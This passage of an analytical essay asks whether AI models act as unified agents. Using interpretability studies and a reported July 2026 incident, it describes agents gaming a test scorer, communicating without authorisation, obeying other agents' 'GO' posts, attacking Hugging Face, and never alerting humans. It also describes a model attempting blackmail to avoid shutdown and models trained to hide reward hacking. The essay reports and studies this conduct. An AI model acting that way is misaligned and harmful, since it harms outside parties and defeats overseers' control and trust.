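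The complaint about review is fair, though outside experts did see the work. Anthropic invited commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replace a journal's independent decision about whether to publish. Others can also check the method, because Gurnee and colleagues released their code and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

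### Whose perspective the workspace carries

A model's workspace does not have to belong to any one character. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained Claude model with its base version as each read a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer felt pain. Midway through the message, the post-trained model's J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels", although it went on to give a similar reply. The researchers conclude that pre-training produces the workspace and post-training fills it with the Assistant's point of view.

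That point of view persisted when the post-trained model played other characters. When it was given one of 40 to play, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in its J-space at the start of its turn, which never happened in the base model. The Assistant Axis shows how far a model has moved from its default character, and the J-space result suggests that some of that character's perspective remains after it has moved. This is evidence that post-training makes a model more unified, at least in how it assesses what it is doing.

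The contents of the workspace can still conflict with what the model writes. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, far more than when they started the reply with the option it preferred. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

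### Several voices in one chain of thought

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues studied the text that models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, as do QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B, so each pair gives a fairly clean comparison of post-training.

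Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, or a shift to another point of view. On the same problems and after adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. The differences between QwQ and its counterpart were larger, at 46 and 38 points.

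To measure diversity, Kim and colleagues had Gemini divide each piece of reasoning among the voices it detected, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and describe its expertise. Personality diversity is the standard deviation of a trait across the voices. For example, if two voices score 2 and 4 for agreeableness, the diversity is 1, and if both score 3, it is 0. For expertise, they turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far the lists were from their average. In one chemistry problem, Gemini found five voices in R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and a specialist who recalled similar reactions.

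The voices in the reasoning models had more diverse expertise than those in the instruction-tuned models. Their personalities also varied more on four of the five traits, especially neuroticism and agreeableness, but less on conscientiousness. The voices disagreed with one another, but most of R1's were disciplined and hard-working.

It is much less certain whether these are separate voices. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often Gemini would find several voices in one person's writing. A student alone with a hard problem might write "Wait, that can't be right", which the study counts as a conflict of perspectives. Testing Gemini on notes from people thinking aloud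 would show how many voices it finds in one person's thinking. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

They also tested whether conversational reasoning improves accuracy. In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate R1, they found an internal feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this feature while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

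The feature clearly matters, but the benefit may come from more frequent checking rather than from a greater diversity of voices. Strengthening the feature also made the model verify its results almost six more times per puzzle. In the researchers' statistical model, verification and three similar habits account for roughly a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from diversity or something unmeasured. Randomly chosen conversational features helped only about 4 percentage points more than features unrelated to conversation, so conversational features in general had a much smaller effect than this one marker of surprise.

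Rewarding a model for correct answers can produce this style by itself. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on the arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for accuracy and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning showed more self-questioning and self-contradiction. By step 120 of 250, Gemini detected two personas in the reasoning that referred to themselves as "we". Training on outcomes here made the reasoning look more like the work of a group, but every voice was helping to solve the same puzzle, and the reward depended on their joint answer.

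### Shared information and shared aims

The two findings are compatible. Gurnee and colleagues examined what a network makes available to its own later processing at each token, whereas Kim and colleagues examined text that builds up over thousands of tokens. A single channel can carry a proposed answer and, a little later, an objection to it. The model also rereads its own text, so one voice's remark becomes part of the input for the next. This explains how both findings could be true, but no one has observed it happening, since the studies used different models and neither traced a written argument through the J-space.

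A common channel or an internal debate doesn't show what a system is trying to achieve. The prosecution and defence in a trial hear the same evidence but want opposite verdicts, while two engineers can argue about a beam because they both want the bridge to stand.

When Sonnet 4.5 was tested with an opportunity for blackmail, considerations with opposite effects appeared in the same channel, its J-space. The model was working as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Its J-space contained "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the situation was a test. We can't infer from "leverage" alone that the model wanted to blackmail the executive, since anyone reading the emails would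 notice the opportunity. For the same reason, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues could read from models' activations needn't be what the models pursue.

Two models that researchers had trained to misbehave are more informative about aims. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of replies about multiplication, banana bread and itself, but never in a comparison model without that training. The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space when it began ordinary coding work, but not when the subject wasn't code. Signs of an aim can therefore appear in the J-space across many subjects or within only one, and having a shared channel doesn't determine which.

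Developers might be able to use the channel to spread one set of principles more widely. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. When they removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Training the model in what to say in one situation had changed how it acted in another, which is a modest increase in unity.

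Neither study shows a trend from one generation of models to the next. The concept swaps worked in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but these are different sizes from one generation, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes with size. They also tested how models describe experience, and removing J-space directions made the language much more mechanical in Opus 4.6, as it did in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This doesn't show whether Opus 4.6's processing is more unified. In the other study, conversational reasoning was rare in instruction-tuned models of every size, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The difference between R1 and V3 is therefore evidence about training for reasoning. Kim and colleagues didn't compare R1 with an earlier or later reasoning model from the same developer.

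## Whether many copies of a model act as one agent

The shared channel that Gurnee and colleagues found works inside a single running copy of a model. Separate copies affect each other only through messages, so whether thousands of them amount to one agent depends on how they behave towards each other.

### Why copies behave alike

Copies of a model have the same weights, so the same text gives them the same probabilities for the next token. Their answers can still differ, because software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. Asking thirty copies a question once each is the same as asking one copy thirty times. If a model always makes the same mistake, all its copies will make it too.

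*MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing teams of agents, found that each underlying model had its own characteristic pattern of failures. This limits how well copies of a model can correct each other. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to make such systems more reliable, which helps most when errors are independent. Suppose three copies answer yes-or-no questions and each gets 10% of them wrong. The majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time, no better than a single copy, if they always err together.

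Copies of a model can behave alike without a common aim, as the airline's instances did during the storm. Similarly, drivers who hear on the radio that a bridge has closed all take the same detour, but each is trying to reach their own home. We would have better evidence of a common aim if the drivers split up to check different side roads and reported back, and better still if one of them gave up on getting home to direct traffic. For copies of a model, we can look for messages that change what other copies do, division of labour, and instances that give up their own task for a joint one.

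### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. About 1,200 of them began using an improvised message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

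The most detailed account of how the agents coordinated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They had to leave most of the reading to copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

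About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents still looked for a way to pass. They had worked out the answers the test required, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

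### What the number of attackers shows

Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 (about 58%) joined the attack. If each had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the expected number of attackers would be 1,200 × 0.58 = 696, with a standard deviation of √(1,200 × 0.58 × 0.42), or about 17. The actual total is therefore what 1,200 separate choices would produce.

Choices that depend on each other could produce the same total. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

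√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where n is the number of agents and p is the chance of joining. With ρ = 0.1 it is about 188 instead of 17, but the expected number is still 696. Correlation would make the total vary widely from one incident to the next, which we can't see from one total.

The timing is more informative. On the morning of 11 July, one agent announced a breakthrough and another confirmed it. Participation among the agents on the board then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Agents that ignored each other would not have changed course together, so the messages influenced them. But this doesn't show that they acted as one agent, because the drivers who heard about the bridge also changed course together.

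### The agents that did not join

The 58% figure includes many agents that weren't on the board at the time of the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. So at most about 53 of the roughly 500 agents that didn't join came from this group. The other 450 or so had stopped using the board by then, or reached it too late to be counted among the 533. METR doesn't report the size of either group, or how many agents considered joining and declined.

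OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that refused, calling the activity unethical in their reasoning and leaving the board. Other agents objected only briefly. One paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Copies with the same weights could therefore reach opposite decisions, depending on what they had read and on chance.

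The two models also seem to have joined the attack at different rates. METR searched for agents that had used the board and found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol, about 35 of its 122 agents joined, or 29%, compared with about 62% for the internal model. These figures are rough, and the gap may not come from a difference in character. The agents had very different reasoning budgets, and OpenAI found that those with larger budgets were more likely to use the board at all.

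Having many copies of a model is a poor safeguard when they all fail in the same way. METR found that only three to six of the 1,200 agents considered alerting a human, and none did. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, we would expect about 12 reports.

### Assignments, holds and signatures

METR sorted most of the messages by type. Between 7 and 13 July, about 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked questions or made requests, and 3,800 organised work directly, for instance by claiming a job or asking others to pause. Almost 25,000 messages were to or from a named agent, and METR considers this count conservative.

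One agent with an unusually large budget became an important coordinator. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board, took over that agent's notes, and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. But no agent was in charge of everything, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

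Agents came to behave similarly in two ways. When the board became crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. We would expect this similarity from two copies facing the same problem. Later, an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and deliberately copied the arrangement, an example of influence through messages.

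The agents also developed rules for shared work, and sometimes followed them carefully. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to restore it, because the rules allowed only one agent to write the file. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. OpenAI also quotes a complaint about an agent that had blocked another group's work with constant traffic and ignored requests to pause.

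Confusion over identity became common enough that some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. They treated other copies as separate parties whose claims needed checking. The board resembled a hastily assembled organisation more than a single mind, though an organisation can still have a common aim.

### The reasons agents gave

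METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. These agents joined during the hour when recruitment peaked, and each could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or access | 66 |
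| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The near-unanimous interest in the scorer could equally reflect one common aim or 97 separate aims of the same kind. Every student in a class may want to see the answer key while caring only about their own grade. Knowledge of the scorer would have helped each agent pass its own task, and wanting others to find it too had no downside. Only 21 agents mentioned helping others or strengthening the group.

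This is also the least certain part of the evidence. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the reasons a model writes down aren't necessarily what drives its behaviour. The table covers agents at the moment of joining, so it may miss aims they took on from the group later.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some agents did more than share information. They ran several experiments that carried a high risk of making them fail their own tasks and whose results would be useful only to other agents. One agent volunteered for a test that might permanently end its run. Its transcript stops right after the test, and the other agents warned the group not to repeat it. METR noticed no agents that exploited the group's work while contributing nothing, although agents generally preferred work that would help with their own task.

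These sacrifices are the best evidence for a common aim, but many of the agents that made them had little to lose. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Such a sacrifice can require very little concern for others. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, an expected gain of three passes. An agent with a 1% chance of passing its own task should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own (0.01/3). An agent with a 60% chance would have to value another's pass at more than one fifth of its own (0.6/3). A sacrifice by an agent that still expected to pass would therefore be much stronger evidence of concern for others.

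METR describes an agent that faced roughly this choice and put its assigned task first. It had invented a way for agents, after their own runs ended, to gather information about the scorer for others. It prepared an ambitious version for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

Obedience may explain some of the sacrifices too. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective", tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, and seems to have agreed to go through with it after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions of their simulated fund managers, most of the models switched goals immediately. An agent that adopts a goal because a stranger posts it on a message board may be doing much the same thing, though the stranger is a less legitimate source of instructions.

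### Where the cooperation came from

If the agents had a common aim before they met, it should appear in other settings. OpenAI later gave its models ExploitGym tasks with ChatGPT's software and instructions, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the situation rather than on a fixed purpose in the weights.

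The readiness to cooperate probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

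This trend occurred within one training run, not between generations. The incident can't be used to compare generations either, because OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in competence would also complicate any comparison with older models. GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person a few minutes, so its copies could hardly have run a joint project for days, even if they were willing to help each other.

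### Teams that fail to work together

Many deliberately built teams consist of copies of one model, each with a different role, such as programmer or tester. To study how such teams fail, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent*. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three groups of these failures: poor design, such as unclear roles; agents working at cross purposes; and inadequate checking of results.

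*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, based on a smaller set of just over 200 records. The 37% includes breakdowns in communication and conflicting objectives, so even members of a purpose-built team can work against each other. These percentages are shares of the failures and don't measure how often teams fail. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not fix all of the problems, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organised group.

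A team of agents may not do better than one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites work by Xu and others (2026) in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. It also cites evidence that agents debating a question can pressure a correct minority into giving up its view. The team then looks more unified because its members agree, but its answer is worse.

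Something similar may have happened on the message board. The agents believed a scorer would check how they had found their answers, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to evade one, and agents repeated the mistake to newcomers in messages on the board. But METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

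*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification of these failures, based on discussions that lasted several rounds and ended in a wrong answer. Because it leaves out successful discussions, it can't show how often messages help. To find a trend, researchers would need to test successive models in teams with the same roles, tools and tasks, and compare each team with one agent working alone. They could then give team members conflicting tasks and see whether copies of newer models were more willing to give up a task they expected to complete.

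### Products with several models inside

The attackers in July were instances of two different models, so their joint effort wasn't the work of either model alone. A commercial product can also combine models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send some requests to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Users saw one name and one conversation, but different models could write successive replies. In this respect, ChatGPT was a small version of the collections of services that Drexler described.

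Routing can distort measurements of unity. Suppose a product's router sends 70% of requests to a fast model that always answers yes to a certain question, and the rest to a reasoning model that always answers no. The product will answer yes 70% of the time and look like one inconsistent agent, although each model is consistent. If the developer later replaces the pair with a single model, the product will become more consistent even if the new model is no more consistent than the old ones. Researchers comparing generations therefore need to record which model produced each answer as well as the name of the product.
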